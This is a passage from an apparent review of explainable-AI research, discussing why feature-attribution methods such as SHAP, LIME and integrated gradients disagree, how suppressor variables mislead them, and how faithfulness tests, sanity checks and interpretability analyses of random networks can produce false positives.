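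The paper's "no free lunch" theorem, described in the previous section, generalises this example to any model that no single weighted sum can fit. An explanation that fits such a model well in one neighbourhood fails at some other input, and the proof constructs a second neighbourhood around that failure. The second neighbourhood may be far from the original input, so the theorem rules out a method that is best everywhere, but not one that is good enough for every change a particular user cares about.

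An experiment in the same paper shows that the choice of neighbourhood can determine which explanation methods perform best. The researchers trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from data about countries, then altered the features that each method had ranked least important. If a ranking is good, altering these features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

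Explanations can also disagree when features interact. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) illustrates this with the model f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A method that measures x₁ on its own averages over both values of x₂, so the effects 3x₁ and −3x₁ cancel to zero. A method that measures x₁ with all other features in place gives it 3x₁x₂. If the cases are split by the value of x₂, both methods give 3x₁ when x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ when x₂ = −1. GRANITE searches for such splits automatically. Splitting the cases removes the disagreement without changing the model or the methods, so the disagreement came from the range of cases the methods averaged over, not from a miscalculation.

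Settings within one method can also change its explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection from radar images, describes how attributions shift with the baseline and with how researchers cover parts of the image. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey therefore advise first checking that both explain the same output, use the same features and treat missing features the same way. They consider a disagreement between, say, integrated gradients and SHAP uninformative until these choices match. But if one method ranks the features differently each time it runs with the same settings, the method itself is unstable.

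### Repeated runs of one method

SHAP can give different scores for the same prediction. Calculating the exact Shapley value of one of d features requires all 2^(d−1) combinations of the other features, so the software usually samples combinations. It also fills in the features it treats as absent with values from a small background sample of other cases, so the scores change with the background sample.

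Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP's explanations vary with the background sample. They ran SHAP five times on the same model and input, each time drawing a new sample of 100 background cases, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. They repeated this for five types of model on four datasets about income, credit and diabetes. In one example from German Credit, a model rejected an applicant with high confidence. One run listed credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features, while another listed savings, checking account and credit history.

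That example is extreme for German Credit, where the feature with the largest average score kept first place in about 96–97% of runs with the same type of neural network. The problem was much worse on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, where the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs.

A common measure of stability, the distance between two lists of scores, can miss changes in which features rank highest. Hwang and colleagues compared measures of stability, including this one, with benchmarks for randomly generated explanations. Almost no pairs of runs exceeded the benchmark for distance, but up to 49% exceeded the one for changes in the top three features. When two features are nearly tied, with scores of 0.031 and 0.030 for example, a tiny error can swap their ranks while barely changing the distance. The swap does little harm to a reader who sees the scores,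 but a lender who sends applicants only their top three reasons may send different reasons after each run.

Better sampling helped only partly. A method that chooses more representative background cases reduced changes in the leading feature on the Give Me Some Credit dataset from 42.9% to 32.0%. Summarising the background as a few cluster centres made repeated runs agree much more with each other but less with the result from the full background. For a decision tree, 89% of the top-three lists differed from that result by more than the benchmark, compared with 6% under random sampling. Larger samples are slow to process. Even with 100 background cases, a single run explaining 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

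Once someone has chosen the population to compare an applicant with, each feature has one correct Shapley value. If two runs rank different features first, at least one is wrong about that population, even if each is correct for its own 100 background cases. The explanation is meant to describe the population, so the disagreement is an error, and more computation can reduce it. Hwang and colleagues could not control every random step in the SHAP software, so some of the variation may come from sampling feature combinations as well as background cases.

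### Many equally accurate models

Even an exact explanation describes only the model that somebody happened to train. Many other models may predict about as well, and statisticians call them the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model and θ is a small tolerance, the set is:

Rashomon set = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

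*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP feature rankings from pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed when the models were of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one illustration, both types classify a defendant as high risk, but the tree-based model gives most weight to prior convictions and the linear model to age.

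Thackshanaramana concludes that equivalent predictions do not guarantee equivalent explanations, but this definition of equivalence requires only that two models give the same yes-or-no answers on the dataset. The models can still give a person different risk scores or respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. SHAP runs each model on artificial combinations of features, so its explanations reflect these differences, and each explanation can be correct about its own model.

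Li, whose simulated credit scores appeared in the previous section, proposes reporting a set of explanations instead of one. This Rashomon explanation set is:

{E : d(E, E_S) ≤ θ and f_E is in the Rashomon set}

Here E_S is the true relation between features and outcomes, d measures how far an explanation departs from it, and f_E is a model that takes the explanation E as one of its inputs. An explanation must therefore be close to the truth and support good predictions. Li tested the second requirement by asking GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to predict the simulated scores. Its typical error was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with one that contained 10% noise and 0.81 with the true one. The noisy explanation still helped, but the formula behind the scores was so simple that the true explanation gave GPT-4o most of it.

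The definition leaves out the most troublesome conflicts. If d behaves like an ordinary distance, any two explanations within θ of the true explanation, E_S, are within 2θ of each other, so the set contains only explanations that nearly agree. Outside simulations, nobody knows E_S. Li's proof that the set is not empty assumes that a badly unfaithful explanation cannot lead to a near-optimal model. That assumption can fail when features are correlated. If debt and the number of credit cards rise and fall together, an explanation that credits the wrong one may still support good predictions.

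A simpler and more useful idea in the same paper is that a feature important in every near-optimal model probably reflects something about the population, while one important in only some of them may reflect the choice of model. Disagreement between these models is then evidence that the data did not determine which features to use.

### Error or different question?

Krishna and colleagues lean towards treating disagreement as a defect. They warn that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations and suggest that methods may produce "differently false explanations" of complex models. But explanations that are each accurate in a different neighbourhood will also diverge more as a model becomes less linear. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Sarpong and Commey, and Herbinger and colleagues all support this second reading, and the stable groups in the COMPAS results fit it better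 than they fit random error. Hwang and colleagues provide the best evidence of a defect, but only for repeated runs of one method. Thackshanaramana's results fit neither reading, because they come from asking the same question about different models.

Disagreement between explanations can do harm even when they answer different questions, because somebody has to choose the question. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, such as debugging or scientific research, the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing, and several explanations are useful because each may reveal something about the model. In an adversarial context their interests conflict, as when a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may challenge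 it as discriminatory. The bank then has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest.

The bank could choose among many explanations of the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit dataset with a common type of model. The bank can also choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the comparison group. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. In a simulated population with two groups, switching between comparing a person with her own group and comparing her with everyone moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another. The bank could make any of these choices without making a false statement or deliberately attacking the explanation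 method. These results show that a bank could select a convenient explanation, but they don't show whether banks do.

Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that comparing methods that measure different things is unfair. They reply that this is their point, because the bank has no principle for choosing which of those things to report. A regulator could fix the method, settings and comparison group in advance. Every lender would then have to answer the same question, and the regulator would not need to identify a single true reason. But lenders could still choose among equally accurate models.

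An outside examiner also cannot check that an explanation matches the model without running the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that if she can run it, she should ignore the bank's explanation and test for discrimination directly.

A correct explanation may also reveal very little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the functions that the model might be. Knowing the model's prediction for a person rules out some of them, and knowing the explanation can rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if the functions left after it are less complex, as a group, than those left after the prediction alone. It measures complexity roughly by how well the group can fit random labels.

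By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. An applicant who knows only that her score rises by half a point per $1,000 at her current income can infer nothing about her score at a slightly higher income, because the slope could change immediately. The gradient becomes informative if the lender also guarantees limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope changes. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose such properties or give explanations that hold throughout a region around the applicant. A lender that did so would have less freedom to choose a convenient explanation, since a claim about a whole region is easier to prove false than a claim about one point.

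## Whether an explanation describes the model or the data

A feature can improve a model's predictions without being related to the outcome. Suppose a disease strikes people whose blood pressure is high for their age, and is equally common at every age. Age alone doesn't help a doctor guess whether a patient is ill, but it helps her interpret his blood pressure. Statisticians call age a suppressor variable here because a model can use it to cancel irrelevant variation in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that popular explanation methods systematically attribute importance to suppressors, leading readers to draw false conclusions about the outcome.

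### Two examples with a known answer

In their first example, the outcome Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1. One feature is the outcome plus noise, and the other is only noise:

X₁ = Y + N₁

X₂ = N₂

Suppose both noise terms have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A model that predicts +1 whenever X₁ is positive is right about 84% of the time, while X₂ alone does no better than chance. But X₂ is correlated with the noise in X₁, so the best model subtracts part of it, using X₁ − 0.8 × X₂. This cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36 and raises accuracy to about 95%.

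For example, suppose Y is +1 and both noise terms are −1.5. Then X₁ is −0.5, and a model that used only X₁ would wrongly predict −1. The best model computes −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7 and correctly predicts +1.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what common methods return for data of this kind. The table applies some of those methods to X₁ = −0.5 and X₂ = −1.5. Interventional SHAP describes the model, while conditional SHAP spreads credit among correlated features.

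| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −0.8 |
| Interventional SHAP | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Change in the nearest counterfactual | −0.43 | +0.34 |

Both versions of SHAP give most of the credit to the suppressor, X₂, which is unrelated to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues also found that LIME and integrated gradients credit X₂. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had reported the same weakness in many popular methods, using artificial data in which the researchers knew which features were related to the outcome.

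Wilming and colleagues add that a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature. Their example depends on the units, however, because the suppressor varies much less than the informative feature. If both are measured in standard deviations, the suppressor in this example always has the smaller weight.

In the second, simpler example, X₁ = Y − X₂ and X₂ is independent of Y, so the model X₁ + X₂ recovers the outcome exactly. Suppose Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, which makes X₁ equal to −2. If both features average zero, the interventional Shapley values are −2 for X₁ and +3 for X₂. They add up to the correct prediction of 1, but X₂ gets more credit even though it is unrelated to Y, while X₁, which is related to Y, appears to count against the prediction. Conditional SHAP also favours X₂. If X₂ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the values are about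 0.39 for X₁ and 0.61 for X₂.

### Deletion tests and linear models

Researchers often check an attribution by deleting the features it ranks highly and measuring how far accuracy falls. In the first example, deleting X₂ lowers accuracy from 95% to 84%. Shuffling its values between cases lowers accuracy to 78%, because the model then subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in X₁. By this test X₂ is important, so an explanation that assigned it no importance would look wrong. Haufe and colleagues conclude that deletion tests fail in the same way as the methods they are supposed to check.

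Using an interpretable model does not solve the problem either. The models in both examples are linear, with two weights that anyone can read. A doctor might use a simple rule for the disease, such as blood pressure minus half the patient's age. This rule implies only that, of two people with the same blood pressure, the older is less likely to be ill, but the doctor might take the minus sign to mean that age protects people. Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. They accept that a model with few features leaves less to investigate, but any of those features could still be a suppressor.

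The same weights can be optimal for data in which X₂ is informative. Suppose X₂ is −0.8 × Y plus noise unrelated to the noise in X₁. The best model is again X₁ − 0.8 × X₂, but now X₂ alone predicts the outcome correctly 79% of the time. A method that examines only the model must give the same explanation for both datasets, so it cannot show whether X₂ is related to the outcome.

### The argument in steps

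Haufe and colleagues' argument has four premises:

1. People use attributions to check models against expert knowledge, to discover new associations, and to decide what to change in the world.
2. Each of these uses assumes that a feature with a non-zero score is statistically associated with the outcome. A method for which this always holds has what Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property.
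3. The most accurate model possible may have to give weight to a feature with no such association.
4. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations pass that weight on to the reader as importance or as a suggested change.

They conclude that these methods cannot reliably serve any of the three purposes unless the reader also knows how the data arose.

The two examples prove the third premise, and the formulas of Wilming and colleagues support the fourth. Neither the examples nor the formulas show how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread and suggest lighting and weather in photographs as possible cases, but do not measure how common they are. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be completely unrelated to the outcome. It is unclear how much credit a suppressor should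 get when it has its own weak relation to the outcome.

### The objection that the model does use the feature

The second premise is easier to dispute, because someone may want to explain the model rather than the outcome. The output of X₁ − 0.8 × X₂ changes when only X₂ changes, so an explanation that gave X₂ zero importance would be wrong about the model's input-output function. A developer would also want to know about the risk this dependence creates. If X₂ came from a sensor that broke and began to produce unrelated noise of the same size, accuracy would fall to 78%, which is worse than if the model had never used X₂.

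Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what "using a feature" means. In the second example, the model's output always equals Y and is independent of X₂, because the model uses X₂ to cancel X₂'s influence on X₁. If X₂ rises by one in the world, X₁ falls by one and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits X₂ in the model's input without changing X₁.

This distinction matters when someone checks a model for discrimination. Suppose an aptitude test underrates women by 10 points, and a hiring model corrects for this by adding 10 points to their scores. An attribution method would correctly show that the model depends on sex, and a regulator might order the employer to remove that feature. The bias in the test would then affect every decision. To avoid this mistake, the regulator needs to know why the model depends on sex.

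Checking a model against expert knowledge has a similar problem. A radiologist who sees that a model relies on tissue she knows is unrelated to cancer might reject it even though it is accurate, because she cannot tell that it uses the tissue to correct for something else. A biologist could spend months testing a highlighted gene that has no connection with the disease.

These replies show that a correct description of the model is not enough for the purposes Haufe and colleagues list, but they don't show that the description is false. The Shapley values of −2 and +3 are correct for the function X₁ + X₂, and mislead only a reader who takes them as claims about the outcome. Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different explanations. They mention a developer who wants a list of every feature the model uses, so that she can drop the rest. That list would have to include any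 suppressor the model uses.

### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

Researchers also disagree about which version of SHAP to use. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost all purposes, arguing that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management. They argued that the interventional version, which runs the model on combinations of values that never occur, can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features.

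*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses teenage grandmothers as an example of an impossible combination of feature values. Such combinations do little harm when the aim is to reproduce the model's decision boundary, but they matter more when the aim is to explain the system the data came from, because a model's predictions may be unreliable far from its training examples.

The versions also differ in how they treat what *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls indirect influence. Interventional SHAP never credits a feature that the model does not use, but conditional SHAP can, as it did for body mass index in the mortality model. Chen and colleagues think this can help detect bias. For example, if a lender removes race from its model but keeps postcode, conditional SHAP may still credit race. They note, however, that a simple correlation analysis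 could find the same problem.

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose between interventional SHAP, which they call "true to the model", and conditional SHAP, which they call "true to the data", according to their purpose. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a compromise that splits each Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to relations between features.

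Suppressors complicate this settlement, since conditional SHAP credits them too. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain why with an example about diabetes. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading is:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

In Martin and Haufe's example, breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, and 15% of patients are diabetic. With the noise level they chose, a patient with a reading of 130 has an 87% chance of diabetes if his carbohydrate intake at breakfast was 40, but only a 21% chance if it was 60. The bigger breakfast accounts for more of the high reading, so less of it needs to be explained by diabetes. When they calculated Shapley values from these probabilities, a large breakfast appeared to be evidence against diabetes.

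Statisticians call this collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, so they become associated among people with the same glucose reading even though they are unrelated in the population. A reader who uses the Shapley values to judge whether the two are associated in the population will therefore get the wrong answer. A faulty model cannot be the cause, because the values in this example describe the outcome directly rather than a model's output. They are true to the data in the sense that the probabilities are correct.

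Chen and colleagues' best evidence for conditional SHAP was a simulated drug response in which it recovered more of the relevant genes. That simulation did not test for this problem, because the genes produced the response, whereas in the diabetes example the outcome affects one of the features. They also found that they could spread credit among correlated genes by training a model that spreads its weights among them and then using interventional SHAP. This worked about as well, and the model took seconds to train, compared with six hours for part of the conditional calculation.

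### Methods designed to reject suppressors

One remedy, called Pattern, replaces each feature's weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the first of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the covariance for X₂ is 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, while the covariance for X₁ is 1.36. Wilming and colleagues found that several other methods give X₂ a value of zero, all of which use statistics from the data as well as the model.

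The result for X₂ is exactly zero only because the model is the best one possible. If training had produced the weight −0.5 instead of −0.8, the covariance would be 0.3. Pattern would also give a non-zero score to a feature of pure noise that a badly trained model relied on. That would be useful for debugging, but it means that a non-zero score does not guarantee an association with the outcome.

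*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first uses LIME or a similar method to fit a weighted sum to the model near one input. It then takes real training examples from the same neighbourhood and measures how closely each feature varies with that sum. The researchers used the sum because comparing features with the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model.

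They illustrate the method with two signals, A and B, and a disturbance D:

x₁ = A + D, x₂ = B − D, x₃ = D

The outcome is positive when A and B have the same sign. The best model multiplies (x₁ − x₃) by (x₂ + x₃), which removes the disturbance, leaving A × B. When A is 1 and B is 3, the gradient of this product is 3 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −2 for x₃. PatternLocal keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between x₁ and x₂ but assigns zero to x₃, the suppressor.

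The derivation assumes that features are correlated within the neighbourhood as they are in the whole dataset, which is true only if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very small neighbourhood, the correlations almost disappear and PatternLocal returns nearly the original weights, including the suppressor's. The neighbourhood therefore has to be small enough for a weighted sum to fit the model but large enough to preserve the correlations.

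Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images of simple block shapes on noisy backgrounds, where the correct pixels were known. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform, explains that smoothing the noise turns some background pixels into suppressors because they become correlated with pixels in the shape. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on most of the nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, it did no better than two edge-detection filters, and sometimes did worse. Those filters use only the image, so a method can score high on this task without any information about the model.

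The researchers also tuned every method's settings on images with known answers. This made the comparison fair, but real datasets have no such answers to tune on. PatternLocal needs training examples that line up with one another, as medical scans often do but ordinary photographs do not.

Testing features one at a time has a different weakness, which Martin and Haufe illustrate with an outcome that is the product of two features. Each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. A method that measured each feature's association with the outcome separately would give both a score of zero.

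Distinguishing this interaction from suppression requires knowing how the data arose. Suppose instead that X₂ is a nuisance that randomly flips the sign of a measurement, so that X₁ = Y × X₂. The three variables then take the same combinations of values, with the same frequencies, as when Y = X₁ × X₂, but X₂ is a suppressor in the first case and a cause of the outcome in the second.

Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, therefore uses a causal diagram, which shows how variables affect one another. It bases the importance of breakfast on what would happen if someone set everyone's glucose to a given level, rather than on a comparison of people who happen to have the same glucose reading. Setting the level breaks its link to breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit. Interventional SHAP, despite its name, changes the numbers that go into a model, not the quantities in the world.

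In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look like evidence against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign. Martin and Haufe also applied cc-Shapley to real measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations were known. Its scores were closer than ordinary Shapley values to the importance of each protein considered alone. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because their product example shows that scores that consider each feature alone can be wrong.

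cc-Shapley needs a causal diagram that someone must supply or estimate, which often requires expert knowledge. It also needs two trained models for each feature and each combination of the other features. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 such combinations. Because cc-Shapley describes the outcome rather than the output of a particular model, it cannot show that a lender's model has learned something wrong.

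### The demand for formal definitions

Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, Haufe and colleagues blame these problems on researchers who design methods before deciding what the methods are for. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, never defined which features LIME ought to highlight, so in effect a feature counts as important if LIME highlights it. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what a particular group of users needs to know, and turn that need into a mathematical problem, before they design a method. The researchers would then prove what the method can do and test it on data with known answers.

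Defining a problem can reveal what information a solution requires. Haufe and colleagues cite research on recourse, the steps a person can take to get a different decision. Defining the task mathematically let researchers prove that a general solution requires complete knowledge of the causal process behind the data. They then developed methods for cases where that knowledge is incomplete.

A formal definition can also be wrong. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users want, and they suggest having teams from several disciplines check it. Their own statistical association property needs such a check. Taken literally, it requires a method to assign zero importance to both features in the product example, although those features cause the outcome. Their example of scientific discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction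 between unknown genes, and a method with this property could miss those genes.

Martin and Haufe's proof for cc-Shapley relies on a narrower condition, that a feature must get zero credit if the causal diagram contains no path that could create an association between it and the outcome. The product example has such paths, so cc-Shapley can credit both features. This condition fits the aim of discovery better than the original property, but applying it requires a causal diagram.

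## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model behaviour or computation it claims to describe, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

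People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would have to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to leave out human opinion, including "correct" explanations written by people. Yet 44.1% of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 23.5% either did not check faithfulness or assumed it.

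An unfaithful explanation can help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when they saw meaningful words highlighted, and so would rely on it more when it was right, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

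### Completeness and robustness

Completeness is the extent to which an explanation covers everything that mattered. "Missed payments lowered her score" is faithful to the lender's model in the earlier example, but it leaves out income and savings. In feature attribution, completeness has a narrower meaning: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline. An unfaithful explanation can easily meet this condition. The loan applicant scored 14 points below average, and an explanation that attributed all 14 to missed payments would add up correctly but still be wrong about the model.

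An explanation method is robust if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. Tests of robustness assume that a model treats similar cases alike for similar reasons. In one test, researchers add a constant to every input and check whether the explanation changes when the decision does not. A method that gave "income" as the explanation for every applicant would be perfectly robust but often wrong. A faithful explanation may have to change abruptly where the model does, as at the $40,000 income threshold in an earlier example.

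### Deleting inputs

In a deletion test, researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. They may also keep only those features and check whether the output stays the same. Both tests assume that features contribute independently. At least on the altered inputs, passing the first test shows that the output depends on the chosen features, and passing the second shows that they are enough to produce it.

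An explanation can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Suppose a model labels a film review negative if it contains "boring" or "dreadful". One review contains both words, but the explanation names only "boring". If a researcher keeps that word and deletes the rest, the label stays negative, so the explanation passes. If she deletes only "boring", the label also stays negative, so the explanation fails. The word is sufficient for the label but not necessary. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the same problem in research on graphs, where deleting just one of two sufficient patterns makes that pattern look unimportant.

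Deleting features also produces inputs unlike any in the training data, such as photographs with grey squares in them. The output may change because the model has never seen such an input, as *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out. A feature that passes the deletion test may also still be unrelated to the outcome, since deleting a suppressor variable lowers accuracy too.

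### Removing inputs and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposes a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. Hooker and colleagues remove the highest-ranked pixels from every image, train a new model on the altered images and measure how far accuracy falls. Because the new model has seen altered images in training, a fall suggests that the missing pixels carried useful information, not that the images were unfamiliar. The test takes a lot of computation because they repeat the training five times for each explanation method and each amount removed.

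The retrained model, however, is not the model that the explanation described. Suppose the words "refund" and "money" always appear together in customer complaints, and the original model uses only "refund". An explanation that identifies "refund" as important passes a deletion test, because removing the word changes the original model's output. It fails ROAR, because a new model trained without "refund" can use "money" and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. ROAR therefore tests what information the data contain more than what the original model used.

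*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy held until 70% of the pixels had been removed when integrated gradients or guided backpropagation were used to select them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR, although the method's scores always add up as the narrow sense of completeness requires.

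Part of such a result may come from the test's bias towards blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports that smoothing its own method's maps raised the method's score to match those of two methods with smoother maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a new model can fill in scattered gaps but not a missing patch.

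### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on anything the model has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained models on shuffled labels. These models memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

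When the network's weights were randomized, maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a model.

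With integrated gradients and Gradient × Input, a bird in one photograph remained visible in the maps after much of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, which someone looking at the maps would have missed. When the comparison took signs into account, the correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

The test assumes that a faithful explanation must change when the model's weights change. Passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way, so a method that converted the weights into meaningless noise would also pass.

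Failing the sanity check can also mislead, because the result depends on the task. If a picture contains one object on a blank background, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight that object. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, highlighting the relevant object for the trained model and giving a visibly different map for the random one. Adebayo and colleagues had good reason to reject judging maps by eye, but their results do not show that guided backpropagation ignores the weights in every setting.

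### Intervening on internal components

Researchers test explanations of a network's internal computation by changing one part of the network, such as the units that respond to birds' wings, and observing the output. If the output changes as the explanation predicts, this is evidence of cause and effect, which a correlation between activations and outputs cannot provide. The test assumes that the intervention isolates the part's role, which is false when other parts can take over that role.

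*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two internal units, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. To test the explanation "A does the work", a researcher sets B to zero and finds that the output is still always right. The explanation "B does the work" passes the same test. Forcing one unit to 1 when the input is 0 separates them:

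| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction from "A alone" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction from "B alone" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction from "A or B" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because A and B are interchangeable. A careful researcher who had only the first two columns as evidence would report that either unit might be enough. The extra interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network the backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

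More flexible interventions can also make an unfaithful explanation score well. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a simple algorithm, search for the activations that correspond to each of its variables, and swap those activations between inputs. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) scored over 80% on networks with random weights by allowing complicated, non-linear correspondences. They conclude that without limits on the search, a high score is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm, because the search can supply structure that the network lacks.

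### Plausible explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

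The paper, published in December 2025, collects similar false positives from AI research, where saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It also tests BERT, an early language model, with random weights on 300 film reviews. Some activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, although it would not remove the harder cases, in which the explanation does clearly better than chance but no better than the same analysis of a random network.

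Some of the harder cases involve sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A larger language model described each SAE feature from examples of text that activated it, then used that description to judge which words would activate the feature. For the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

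Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, and an SAE can find those patterns. Heap and colleagues therefore allow that the SAE might be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs. If so, the descriptions are correct, and the error is to treat a high score as proof that the network learned the feature.

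In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the language model. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some components stayed at or near random starting values, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72.

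Training still adjusted the other components of these restricted SAEs, so they were not wholly random. In one version, each feature's direction could move by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. A separate experiment avoids this difficulty by using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can therefore summarise activations well without finding most of the features that produced them.

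### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. They would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

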